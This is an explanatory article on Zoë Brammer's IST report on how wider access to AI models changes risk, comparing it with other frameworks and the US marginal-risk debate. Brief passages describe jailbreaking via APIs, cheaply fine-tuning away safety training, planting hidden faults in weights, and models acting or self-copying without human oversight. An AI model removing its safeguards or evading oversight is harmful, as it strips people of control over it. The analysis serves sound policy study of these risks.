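# Zoë Brammer's work on AI model access and risk at the Institute for Security and Technology

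## Zoë Brammer's career and security research

Zoë Brammer is a technology policy researcher who works on strategic foresight at Google DeepMind. She was previously a senior associate at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she worked on ransomware, the security of open-source software, and AI. Her main work on AI is *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report that IST published in December 2023. It examines how the danger from an AI model changes as its developer gives outsiders more access to it. Brammer sorted models into seven levels of access, rated six kinds of risk at each level, and found that most of the risks grow as access increases.

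In 2023, people in the AI field disagreed about how openly companies should share their models. That February, Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. A week after Meta began taking requests, someone leaked the model online, and programmers were soon building variants of it and then variants of those. Some employees of Google and OpenAI called this kind of openness dangerous. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the growing secrecy at those two companies a "huge mistake". Brammer came to the dispute from cybersecurity, where people had argued about open and closed software for decades.

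### The basic terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Brammer uses a narrower definition from a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and others. This definition covers models that do well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Brammer explains this with an analogy from the writer George Lawton, who imagines a network of knobs wired together. The trainer gives the network an input, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the knobs to improve the next result. The weights are the final knob settings. Finding good settings for a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying them is as easy as copying any other large file.

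Most people who use AI never handle the model's weights. They have access through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests and get answers back. The developer can monitor those requests, limit how many a user makes, filter out harmful ones, and cut a user off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour or fit it to a task, including to remove the developer's safeguards. In 2023 Brammer wrote of "downloadable" and "fully open" models; "open-weight" has since become the usual term. "Open source" is a less reliable label. Meta used it for LLaMA 2 while forbidding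 people to train other models on it, a restriction that the usual definition of open-source software does not allow.

### From IST to Google DeepMind

Brammer earned degrees in international relations and economics at Clark University and completed the General Course, a visiting year, at the London School of Economics. In what seems to be her earliest profile, Tech Policy Press described her as a senior analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) with an interest in ransomware, cryptocurrency and internet infrastructure. She later became Senior Associate for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies. IST credits her on its alumni page with work on four projects, which dealt with access to AI models, ransomware, open-source software, and the effect of digital technology on thinking and democracy.

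It is unclear when Brammer left IST. She was still there on 13 December 2023, when it launched the access report, and she is listed as a contributor to another IST report in June 2024, though contributors need not be staff. The AI Summit London conference later introduced her as a Public Policy Manager at Google DeepMind. The SXSW London festival introduced her as Strategic Foresight Manager, and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, adds that she focuses on the future of AI for science. None of these profiles is dated, but the policy post probably came first, since the summit's profile lists it directly after IST.

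*Science 2030*, an article Brammer wrote at Google DeepMind with Vora and two other co-authors, dates from April 2025 or later, because it mentions the AI 2027 scenario, which appeared that month. It argues that policy papers, roundtables and government requests for information are often too slow or too vague for such a fast-moving technology. It recommends role-playing games, in which players have to make decisions under the pressures that real officials and companies face. Brammer's own work at IST had consisted largely of papers, roundtables and at least one response to a government request for information. Google DeepMind has since presented the game at *Decision-Making at the Edge*, a session at SXSW London, with a British research agency and the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay.

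Brammer has made no known public statement on access to AI models since she left IST. Google DeepMind's positions on the subject are not evidence of her views.

### How IST works

IST's staff usually choose a security problem, bring together experts from companies, government, research and civil society for private meetings, and turn what they learn into a report with recommendations. Because the meetings are private, company employees can speak frankly without speaking for their employer, but readers see the conclusions and very little of the argument that produced them.

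The best-known product of this method is the Ransomware Task Force. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. IST ran a four-month sprint in early 2021, and that April the task force, with more than sixty experts, published a framework of 48 recommendations. In an October 2023 response to the US government's *Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security*, Brammer, Cutler and colleagues (2023) credited the framework with shaping legislation in Congress and providing the basis for several national strategies, though this is IST's own account of its influence. The task force's work continued in 2024 and included testimony to Congress and a map of how information about ransom payments travels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

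Brammer was the task force's lead researcher by October 2023, and Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, also describes her in that role. It is unclear when she took the role, and nothing links her to writing the 2021 framework.

### Log4j and the security of open code

*Castles Built on Sand*, published in April 2023 with a grant from Omidyar Network, is Brammer's longest piece of security research. It concerns open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, reuse and change. She wrote it with Silas Cutler, a malware analyst; Marc Rogers, a former head of security at the internet company Cloudflare; and Megan Stifel, IST's chief strategy officer.

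They base the argument on one flaw in Log4j, a free library, or package of ready-made code, that Java programs use to record what happens inside them. In July 2013 its developers added a feature that let Log4j look things up on other servers while it handled a log entry. Most programs that contained Log4j never used the feature, but it was still available and worked on text from strangers. Without a password, an attacker could send a server a line of text with a lookup hidden in it. Log4j would log the line, follow the address to a machine that the attacker controlled, fetch a piece of Java code and run it. An attacker could also use an easier method to make the server send out its own credentials inside an ordinary request for an internet address.

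The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, more than eight years after the feature was added. Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, had reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which runs the Log4j project. Cloudflare later found attempts to exploit it from 1 December. Within a day of the announcement, criminals were using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and within a week ransomware groups were using it too.

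The repair was much slower. Log4j was often embedded deep inside other products, so many companies did not know they had it. In the weeks after the disclosure, nearly 65 per cent of downloads were still of the vulnerable version, and four months later the figure was 36 per cent.

Brammer and colleagues conclude from the story that companies normally review the code their own programmers write but add open-source code to their products with no comparable review, even though it makes up 70 to 90 per cent of modern software, according to a Linux Foundation estimate they cite. That leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are few and mostly volunteers. Brammer and colleagues count fourteen for Log4j.

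They want companies that save money by using open code to share responsibility for it. These companies would test it as strictly as their own code, report bugs to the original developers instead of quietly fixing their own copy, and help pay for upkeep. The US government could encourage this through its purchasing rules, and lawmakers could reconsider who is liable when insecure software causes damage.

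Brammer and colleagues want code reviewed earlier in development, before products reach customers, because waiting to patch known flaws can be too slow. Security teams mostly wait for a flaw to become known, look up its severity score, and patch in order of severity. This worked tolerably for Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that came to light in 2014, because attackers took a while to find a dependable way to exploit it. Defenders had no such delay with Log4j. The severity scores weren't much help either. The score for a later flaw in version 2.15 of Log4j rose from three to nine after security experts protested, although the flaw threatened only systems with unusual settings. Brammer and colleagues also want companies to keep a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, so that owners can see at once whether they have the next flaw.

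The Log4j flaw is good evidence that too few people were examining the code, but weaker evidence that company reviewers would have caught it, since it lay in a little-used feature that somebody had added on purpose. The paper also acknowledges that more attention can do harm, citing the flood of junk contributions to open-source projects after a promotional event by the hosting company DigitalOcean.

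Brammer and three co-authors want licences to protect public access to the code, and their remedies assume that most users of a faulty program would like it fixed. That assumption fails for someone who downloads an AI model to misuse it. In their October 2023 submission on AI, the same four warned that market incentives let developers treat security as an afterthought and spread new systems before anyone understands the risks.

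### How the access report was made

By then the access project was well under way. It took six months, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's launch announcement, *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report* (2023). IST's staff did their own research, interviewed experts, surveyed leading AI laboratories, think tanks and universities, and held closed meetings with a working group of developers, researchers and practitioners. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the project. Brammer said at the launch that the early meetings had changed the question, as the group came to see that "open versus closed" did not describe how developers actually release models. The members then argued over the grid of risks and levels through many rounds.

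Fifteen contributors let IST name them, and they came from more than one side of the debate over AI. Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had called that spring for a pause in training the most powerful models. Nathan Lambert has built open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. Other members stayed anonymous, so readers cannot tell what stake they had in the outcome. Brammer notes that members do not necessarily endorse everything in the report, so Lambert's inclusion doesn't mean he accepts its high risk ratings for open models.

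The ratings are best read as carefully organised, informed opinion. Where research was missing, Brammer relied on the group's collective judgement, and she marks where she did so. She knew of no study that had observed one of the six risks, AI systems acting without human control. She does not report how many people answered the survey, what it asked them, or how the group settled its disagreements.

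### Who wrote which report

Brammer is the only named author of the 2023 report, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) calls the Phase I report when contrasting it with its successor. In *Tech security group examines risks from increased access to AI foundation models*, the trade journalist Charlie Mitchell (2023) also wrote that she had prepared it. Louie Kangeter, then an AI policy associate at IST, wrote the successor, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which takes one of Brammer's six risks, malicious use, and proposes ways to reduce it at each stage of a model's life. IST's *AI Risk Busters*, a page about a June 2024 panel discussion, also names Kangeter as the author. Brammer contributed to the 2024 report, but how much of the text reflects her views is unknown.

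AI can help attackers break into computer systems and can help defenders find the weak points first. Brammer chose not to cover the balance between the two, or how openness affects it, and wrote in 2023 that IST would study this in a separate project. IST published a report on that balance in October 2024, written by Jennifer Tang, Tiffany Saade and Steve Kelly. Brammer is not listed as an author or named in the acknowledgements.

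In *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, Tang, Saade and Kelly (2024) concluded that AI favours defenders in the near term because they know their own networks and hold their own source code, and because Western companies and governments had moved first. They based this on published research and on surveys and interviews with people in the security industry. Only the most sophisticated state attackers were likely to be keeping up, though any criminal gang could already use AI to write convincing phishing messages. They thought the longer term was uncertain and possibly "dismal" for organisations with poor defences.

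That was a judgement about the tools of 2024. It also matched the optimism of large technology companies, including Google, whose charitable arm, Google.org, funded the work. Tang and colleagues set out five premises, on content analysis, proof of identity, software safety, security operations, and the scouting of targets. None concerns how freely a developer releases a model, which was the other half of the question Brammer had put aside.

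## Seven levels of access and the risk rating of each

An AI developer can share any part of a model with anyone and withhold the rest, so Brammer uses a gradient of access with seven levels, from fully closed (Level 0) to fully open (Level 6). The parts developers most often release are the architecture (the code that sets out the model's structure), the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the algorithms that adjust the weights during training.

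### What each level gives away

At Level 0, the developer keeps full control of the model. Nobody outside the developer can use or inspect it, and sometimes only part of the staff can. Brammer's examples are DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen.

At Level 1, the developer publishes a technical paper but not the model. The paper can reveal details such as the training process, its settings and the code that cleaned and labelled the data. The developer cannot take this information back or control what readers do with it. How much that matters depends on who reads it. Brammer borrows the idea of a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who gain the most because they are skilled enough to use the paper but could not have made the discovery themselves.

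Level 2 is query API access, which gives users a model's outputs but no direct information about how the model produced them. The developer keeps the usual API controls, including limits on how often users can call the server, which also hinder data scraping. Brammer's example is "ChatGPT-2", apparently a slip, since no such model exists. She refers to ChatGPT when she rates this level for bias.

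Level 3, modular API access, is mainly for researchers. The model stays on the developer's servers, but users can examine some of its components or learn about its training. The developer logs what they do, can trace harm to its source, and can revoke access. Brammer assumes that these controls stop users from fine-tuning the model. A researcher may still learn enough about the hidden parts to make the model easier to copy.

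Downloads begin at Level 4, gated downloadable access, where users have to apply or register first, as with Meta's language model OPT-175B. The developer may know who has a copy, can make users accept terms, and can close their accounts, but it cannot see what they do on their own machines or stop them from passing the files on, as the LLaMA leak showed.

At Level 5, non-gated downloadable access, anyone can download the model and some of its components without registering, paying or accepting terms. The developer can count the downloads but has little idea who is downloading the model. Brammer gives no example of a model at this level.

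At Level 6 the developer publishes every component and cannot withdraw the release. Brammer's examples are BLOOM, a multilingual model built by a coalition of volunteer researchers called BigScience, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI.

Developers lose the most control between Levels 3 and 4, because they can switch off a model on their own servers but cannot recall one that has been downloaded.

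### The six risks

The ratings use a five-step scale from low to high.

| Risk | 0: Fully closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
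| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

In a race to the bottom, AI companies cut corners on safety, security and ethics to release models sooner. Brammer calls this an upstream risk because it comes from how developers build models. She assumes that the winner takes all, so a widely adopted model takes users and future profits from its rivals. Rivals learn little from a closed model or from the answers of a query API. They learn more from a paper or a modular API, including where they could save effort. Once a strong model is downloadable, every competitor can start from it, and the leading labs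 have to stay ahead of it. Gating reduces the risk a little because a developer can refuse access to its competitors. Brammer warns that such races are hard to predict. Without the winner-takes-all assumption, she would need another argument for her high ratings.

Malicious use is a downstream risk, meaning it comes from what users do with a model. It includes fraud, disinformation, surveillance of dissidents and attacks on infrastructure. At Levels 0 and 1, an attacker would have to build or reconstruct the model, which takes great skill and resources. With a query API, an attacker can try to jailbreak the model by wording requests so that it ignores its safeguards. A modular API reveals more about how the model works, and a download lets the attacker alter it in private. Gating leaves some record of who took a copy, but Brammer doesn't think it prevents enough misuse to lower the rating.

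Capability overhang means that a model has abilities its developer did not foresee. One user got ChatGPT to simulate a whole computer. Brammer considers how likely such an ability is to appear, whether it could contribute to other harms, and whether the developer would find and deal with it first. Her working group judged that outsiders discover most of these abilities. The rating for both kinds of API is still low, because the developer can watch for unexpected abilities and cut off access. Users can give downloadable models new abilities through fine-tuning, and the developer may never learn of them.

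Compliance failure happens when terms of use, technical safeguards or laws stop working because developers or users do not follow them. Up to Level 3, the developer enforces the rules itself. After a download, enforcement depends on the user, and Brammer thinks a Level 6 model can spread beyond the reach of any authority. Her text gives two ratings for Level 5. It first rates both gated and non-gated downloads as medium, then raises non-gated downloads to medium-high. The table uses the higher rating because she gives a reason for it, that removing the gate weakens control further.

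Taking the human out of the loop means a model acts on its own decisions without a person checking them, or improves or copies itself without oversight. Brammer's examples include Gorilla, a version of LLaMA from the University of California, Berkeley, that can call other software tools by itself. The developer's design choices matter most here, but someone who downloads a model can undo them. This row has the weakest support of the six because there was no known study to draw on, so Brammer relied on the working group's estimate for all seven ratings.

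### Why the risk of bias rises and falls

The race to the bottom and capability overhang are both rated higher for a paper than for a query API, partly because a paper doesn't fit neatly on the scale, since a developer can publish one alongside any other kind of access. Excluding the paper level, the ratings for five of the six risks, all except bias, never fall as access increases.

Brammer uses "reinforcing bias" for the risk that a model with skewed training data or a flawed design can entrench prejudice and economic inequality. Wider access exposes more people to the biased model, but it also lets more outsiders find the bias. A closed model is rated medium-high because its hidden biases can enter other products unnoticed. Publishing only a paper about the model is rated low because it informs outsiders without spreading the model, provided that the developer describes it honestly. A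 query API has the highest rating because it can bring a model to millions of people who see only its answers.

The rating then falls because users of a modular API are fewer and more expert, and can see more of what lies behind an answer. According to Brammer, downloadable models have even fewer users because running them takes expensive hardware. The rating falls no lower than medium because some users will keep a biased version even after the developer corrects the bias and releases the model again. With a fully open model, the developer cannot find out who those users are.

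The ratings are weakest in how they account for the number of users. A company can download a model once and build it into a product with millions of customers, but Brammer counts this kind of spread only against closed models.

### What the ratings mean

The ratings are ordinal. "High" is worse than "medium", but Brammer does not say by how much, and she gives no probability or estimate of damage for either. She also does not define the five steps. Readers therefore cannot add up a column to get a level's total risk, or assume that a high risk of bias is as serious as a high risk of malicious use.

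Brammer also writes that where there are unknowns, "risk is amplified", so a high rating may reflect evidence of danger, a lack of evidence, or both. Treating unknowns as added risk is defensible for a cautious policymaker, but it makes the ratings a poor forecast of harm.

The table covers only risks. Brammer discusses benefits separately, including better cyber defences, faster science and more competition, but does not rate them for each level of access. The ratings can therefore show where she expects more harm, but not which level is best.

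### Solaiman's gradient of release

Brammer credits her scale partly to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (February 2023). Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. She studied how developers released systems between 2018 and 2022 and described six levels of access.

| Solaiman, February 2023 | IST, December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Level 0: Fully closed |
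| Gradual or staged release | No level |
| No level | Level 1: Paper publication |
| Hosted access, such as a chat website | Level 2: Query API access |
| Cloud-based or API access | Level 2 or Level 3: Modular API access |
| Downloadable | Level 4 (gated) or Level 5 (non-gated) |
| Fully open | Level 6: Fully open |

Brammer's middle levels match Solaiman's only approximately. Solaiman separated a chat website from an API because an API gives researchers more to work with, while Brammer separated APIs by how much they reveal about the model.

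Brammer added the paper level and the risk ratings, and she made gating a level of its own. Solaiman treated gating as a choice that a developer could combine with a website, an API or a download. Solaiman's version handles some cases better. A chatbot that anyone can use and an API open only to vetted researchers differ in who can use them, but Brammer's scale includes that difference only for downloads. Solaiman also showed that greater openness makes a system easier to audit and study but harder to control.

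Brammer acknowledges that she left out timing. In a staged release, a developer publishes a system gradually and looks for misuse between stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, which it released in four sizes over nine months, according to Solaiman. The method can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

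Brammer describes the GPT-2 release under modular API access, where it fits badly because OpenAI was publishing larger and larger versions of the model. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable. Brammer's scale leaves out staged release, which gives a developer time to find problems before taking a step it can't reverse. Two fully open models therefore get the same ratings even if one developer spent nine months checking for problems and the other spent none.

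### From release to usable access

Solaiman returned to the subject with Bommasani and five other co-authors in *Beyond Release* (2025), which cites Brammer's report as an example of research on release decisions. They argue that a release only makes a model available. Whether people can use it depends on resourcing (the hardware and money needed), technical usability (the skills needed and whether there is an easy interface) and utility (what it offers them, such as the languages it handles). Scale, or how many people the model reaches, comes after that.

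Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight models with two closed ones. To run even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines, users needed at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. DeepSeek v3, from a Chinese company, needed about $256,000 worth of chips. Anyone with a web browser could use OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their weights were secret. A closed model with a convenient website can therefore reach far more people, including unskilled criminals, than a free download that few can run. But cost is becoming less of a barrier, and the researchers note that small versions of DeepSeek's next model could run on a personal computer.

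The comparison also shows a gap in the seven levels. Brammer assumes that users at the API levels cannot fine-tune a model, but users could fine-tune all four models compared, including the closed ones. Solaiman and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API can still monitor use and withdraw access, as at Level 3, but it also gives users an ability that Brammer associates with downloads.

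### The RUSI matrix

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published its own matrix for a narrower problem: what can go wrong when a company lets outside evaluators test a closed model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in all, and Google supported the project. The paper excludes open models. The access it describes ranges from sending queries to inspecting and changing the weights under contract, and Brammer's scale has no level for an evaluator with that much access to a closed model.

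The matrix by Hurel and colleagues sets kinds of access against dangers such as theft of the model, tampering and stolen passwords. Unlike Brammer, they define their ratings. A risk is high if the access is a main mechanism of an attack that would otherwise be much harder, medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if it contributes only indirectly. They call the ratings indicative. They count the types of access inconsistently, giving six in the summary and seven in the text, and the matrix has eight rows.

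The most useful addition is the distinction between reading a model's internals and changing them. Anyone who can read the weights can steal them, but being able to change them also makes it possible to plant a hidden fault or remove a safety control, affecting every later user of that model. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access overall.

In the RUSI matrix, Hurel and colleagues put query access among the safest kinds overall but rate its risk of jailbreaks as high, while Brammer rates malicious use through a query API as only low-medium. These ratings are compatible because Hurel and colleagues were judging whether queries are a main route to a jailbreak, and Brammer was judging how much harm users at that level might do. Many of the dangers in the matrix also fall first on the developer, who might have its property stolen, whereas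 Brammer was concerned with harm to individuals, groups and society.

### Where a Mistral model belongs

Placing a real model on Brammer's scale can be harder than the definitions suggest. Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 with downloadable weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. The company has not disclosed the training hardware or cost, according to a later update of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and there is no known public release of the training data.

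This model fits the definition of Level 5 because anyone can download it, but the developer has withheld some components. Brammer gives training data as an example of what developers withhold. The model's risk rating for malicious use would be medium-high. But she puts Mistral 7B, which the same company released on similar terms, at Level 6, where the rating is high.

Mistral's 2023 publications do not support that placement. Brammer cites the company's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (Mistral AI, 2023), which offered the weights under Apache 2.0, code for running the model, and a chat version with no moderation mechanism. The technical paper, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), adds the architecture and test results, and explains that the chat version was fine-tuned on public datasets. Neither document identifies the data used to train the original model. At launch, Mistral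 AI said only that it had designed a "most sophisticated data processing pipeline, from scratch".

Brammer's wording may explain the mismatch. Her list of commonly released components leaves out training data, and she writes that the developer of a downloadable model may withhold "training datasets or model weights". A reader could conclude that publishing the weights makes a model fully open. Mistral 7B would then belong at Level 6, but so would every other open-weight model that anyone can freely download. Level 5 would contain only downloads that do not work, because a model cannot run without its weights. The industry's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Mistral AI writes on its developer page *Model weights* that it "open-sources" its models, although it allows only research use of some of them without a commercial licence.

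The choice of level changes four of the six ratings from medium-high to high: malicious use, capability overhang, compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop. The race to the bottom stays at high and bias at medium. For malicious use, the strict definition seems to set the threshold in the wrong place, since an attacker who wants to fine-tune a model needs its weights but not its original training data. Brammer's evidence for the high rating at Level 6 comes from Llama 2, which was not fully open.

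On both readings, Mistral has given up the ability to withdraw the model. Mistral AI's model card for *Mistral 7B* (2023) lists the model's retirement date as 30 March 2025 and names a replacement, but still links to the weights.

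## The case for limiting access and the marginal-risk objection

Brammer concludes that developers and policymakers should be cautious about letting anyone download powerful models. She argues that safer kinds of access can also deliver many of the benefits of AI. She does not propose a ban on open models or say which models should stay on their developers' servers.

Opponents of restrictions instead measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already allow. A model can be dangerous by Brammer's ratings and still pose very little marginal risk.

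### The argument for caution

The strongest argument for limiting access is that a full release is permanent. Brammer warns that open access may bring "entire categories of risk that cannot be rolled back". A developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later.

She also argues that causing harm with AI takes less work than producing benefits. AI can find security flaws, for example, but this helps defenders only if organisations change how they repair those flaws. Misuse may need only one person or a small group, sometimes with few new resources. Brammer cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

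Much of the damage is also harder to repair than a flaw in ordinary software, because no patch can stop a forged video from deceiving people. Brammer therefore wants to prevent such harms as early as possible, before society has to adapt to them.

Brammer grants that openness lets researchers examine and reproduce each other's work and helps smaller companies compete with the leading labs. But she thinks there are other ways to prevent a monopoly. Developers could use rate limits, gating, and structured access, which gives selected users certain kinds of access. Lawmakers could make developers and users liable for harm.

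Some of the case for limiting access is overstated. By Brammer's own account, major developments came only days apart after LLaMA leaked, so some benefits of openness arrive quickly. Misuse can also require more than access to a model, since a propagandist still needs an audience.

Her answer on competition is weaker. A start-up that builds its product on an API depends on the company that runs the API, and that company may cut off a customer that becomes a rival. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, raised this problem in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA also doubted that published weights would do much for competition among the builders of the largest models, who need enormous computing power.

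### What marginal risk measures

Rishi Bommasani and other Stanford researchers raised the marginal-risk objection in a public comment to NTIA. The agency quotes their request that it consider how far open models "increase risk relative to closed foundation models or preexisting technologies like search engines". If a criminal can get the same help from a closed chatbot, withholding another model's weights prevents little harm and stops everyone else from using them.

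The Stanford group added that several kinds of research on AI safety and security need the weights themselves, which would make structured access through an API only a partial substitute. Other commenters disagreed. RAND, a US research organisation, told NTIA that structured access could provide many of the benefits of open weights with less of the risk.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that restrictions would fail and would slow innovation. These claims reinforce each other because, if developers abroad publish equally capable models, a national restriction deprives law-abiding users of domestic models while attackers can still download foreign ones.

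Brammer comes closest to addressing marginal risk when she discusses technical papers. She writes that a paper's danger depends partly on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether others could have gained the same knowledge by other legitimate means. She does not apply the idea to downloadable models.

Her ratings compare levels of access, which answers part of the objection, but they don't account for other models that are already available. If ten equally capable open models already existed, an eleventh would still get a high rating for malicious use at Level 6, although it would give an attacker almost nothing new.

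### A numerical illustration

The figures in this table are invented. They show the expected yearly damage from two kinds of misuse, before and after the release of an open model.

| Kind of misuse | Before release | After release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fraud | $97 million | $100 million | $3 million |
| Rare, severe attack | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |

Fraud is the larger problem, but the open model adds only 3 per cent to it, because most fraudsters already have other tools. Blocking the release would save at most $3 million a year. To reduce the other $97 million, a government would have to act against fraud itself.

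In the second row, the release raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The total expected damage is much lower than for fraud, but the release adds more than three times as much damage as it does for fraud. Considering marginal risk can therefore strengthen the case for restrictions as well as weaken it.

The measure can understate the combined risk of successive releases. If ten models in a row each add $3 million, each looks harmless beside the last, but together they add $30 million. A comparison with closed models can also make a release look safe only because the closed models are dangerous. NTIA cautioned against this reasoning, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

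### Measuring risk before a release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model does not yet have data on what happens after its release. NTIA acknowledged that most research concerns models already available, which is of little help in predicting what a future release would add to the risk. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the weights are public. This is the best reply to the marginal-risk objection, and it makes Brammer's caution easier to defend. But a developer that waits for proof of safety may withhold a useful model indefinitely.

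Open models tend to match closed ones later, so closed models can give some warning of what open models will be able to do. In comments to NTIA, estimates of this delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", ranged from about six months to a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was closing, while Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

The warning helps only if someone tests the closed models thoroughly and the government can act within months. NTIA said the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Testing can show what a model can do, but not how many people will misuse it or what they would have used instead.

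### From NTIA's questions to its conclusions

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required a public consultation on models with widely available weights. NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

The request names Brammer's report in two footnotes. One, which also cites Solaiman, supports a passage on the spread of open models that people can fine-tune with ordinary computing power. The other cites only Brammer, for the warning that these models and the falling cost of fine-tuning them create opportunities for malicious actors. A third footnote, on the lack of monitoring, refers back to her report.

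NTIA asked for a comparison of the risks of open models with those of closed models, other software and existing sources of information, which Brammer had largely left out. It did not adopt her seven levels or her ratings.

The agency received 332 comments. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce were among those that wanted it to focus on marginal risk. Some had a commercial interest in the outcome, most obviously Meta, which publishes open models. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also accepted marginal risk as the measure, although it thought the biological risks were grave enough for the government to prepare export controls in case it needed them.

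In its July 2024 report, NTIA adopted marginal risk and set three conditions for counting a risk:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, including AI models too small or too limited to meet the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model".
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open models already in circulation.

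The order's definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. NTIA found the clearest added risk in sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, because open models let people produce them quickly and in huge numbers. But most of the models behind these images were too small to meet the definition, so a restriction based on it would have missed the harm with the best evidence.

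The evidence on other dangers was less clear. NTIA judged that no model available in mid-2024 gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, though it warned that future models might. It thought the largest near-term effect on cyberattacks would be in phishing and similar deception. It also reported a dispute over whether cheaper production of disinformation matters much when distribution is harder.

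NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for particular risks and act if a model crossed them, though not necessarily by restricting the weights. In one example, a model helps someone with a master's degree make a weapon from materials that suppliers sell without legal limits. The government could then restrict either the model or the materials.

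The July report cites Solaiman rather than Brammer on openness as a spectrum, and it does not cite Brammer in its analysis of risks and benefits. Her work helped NTIA describe the problem in February, but there is no sign that it shaped the July report's conclusion.

### US policy since 2024

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration's *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged the development of open models. In November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

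Part of the argument in Washington has moved from whether models should be open to which country makes them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

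Their findings support the claim that restrictions in one country would achieve little by themselves. If American developers stopped publishing weights, the Chinese models would still be online. Brammer made a similar point in 2023, when she noted that effective regulation would have to deal with Falcon 40B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates. The companies' experience also weakens her claim that the benefits of openness take significant time and resources to realise. But the House report is poor evidence on criminal misuse, because it deals mainly with American dependence on Chinese models.

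### Open models and real attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre provided more direct evidence on 24 November 2026, when it reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

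Open models do contribute to real misuse, as Brammer expected. How much they add is still unclear, because the same account shows attackers using a substitute. If every open model disappeared, some of these people would buy resold access instead. Others might find it too expensive, or lose access when the developer closed the account. Estimating marginal risk would require knowing how many people belonged to each group, and the published account does not give those numbers.

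The agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This fits the fraud row of the illustration better than the row for a rare, severe attack. It also suggests that better defences would prevent more of this harm than limits on new releases, particularly when capable open models are already available.

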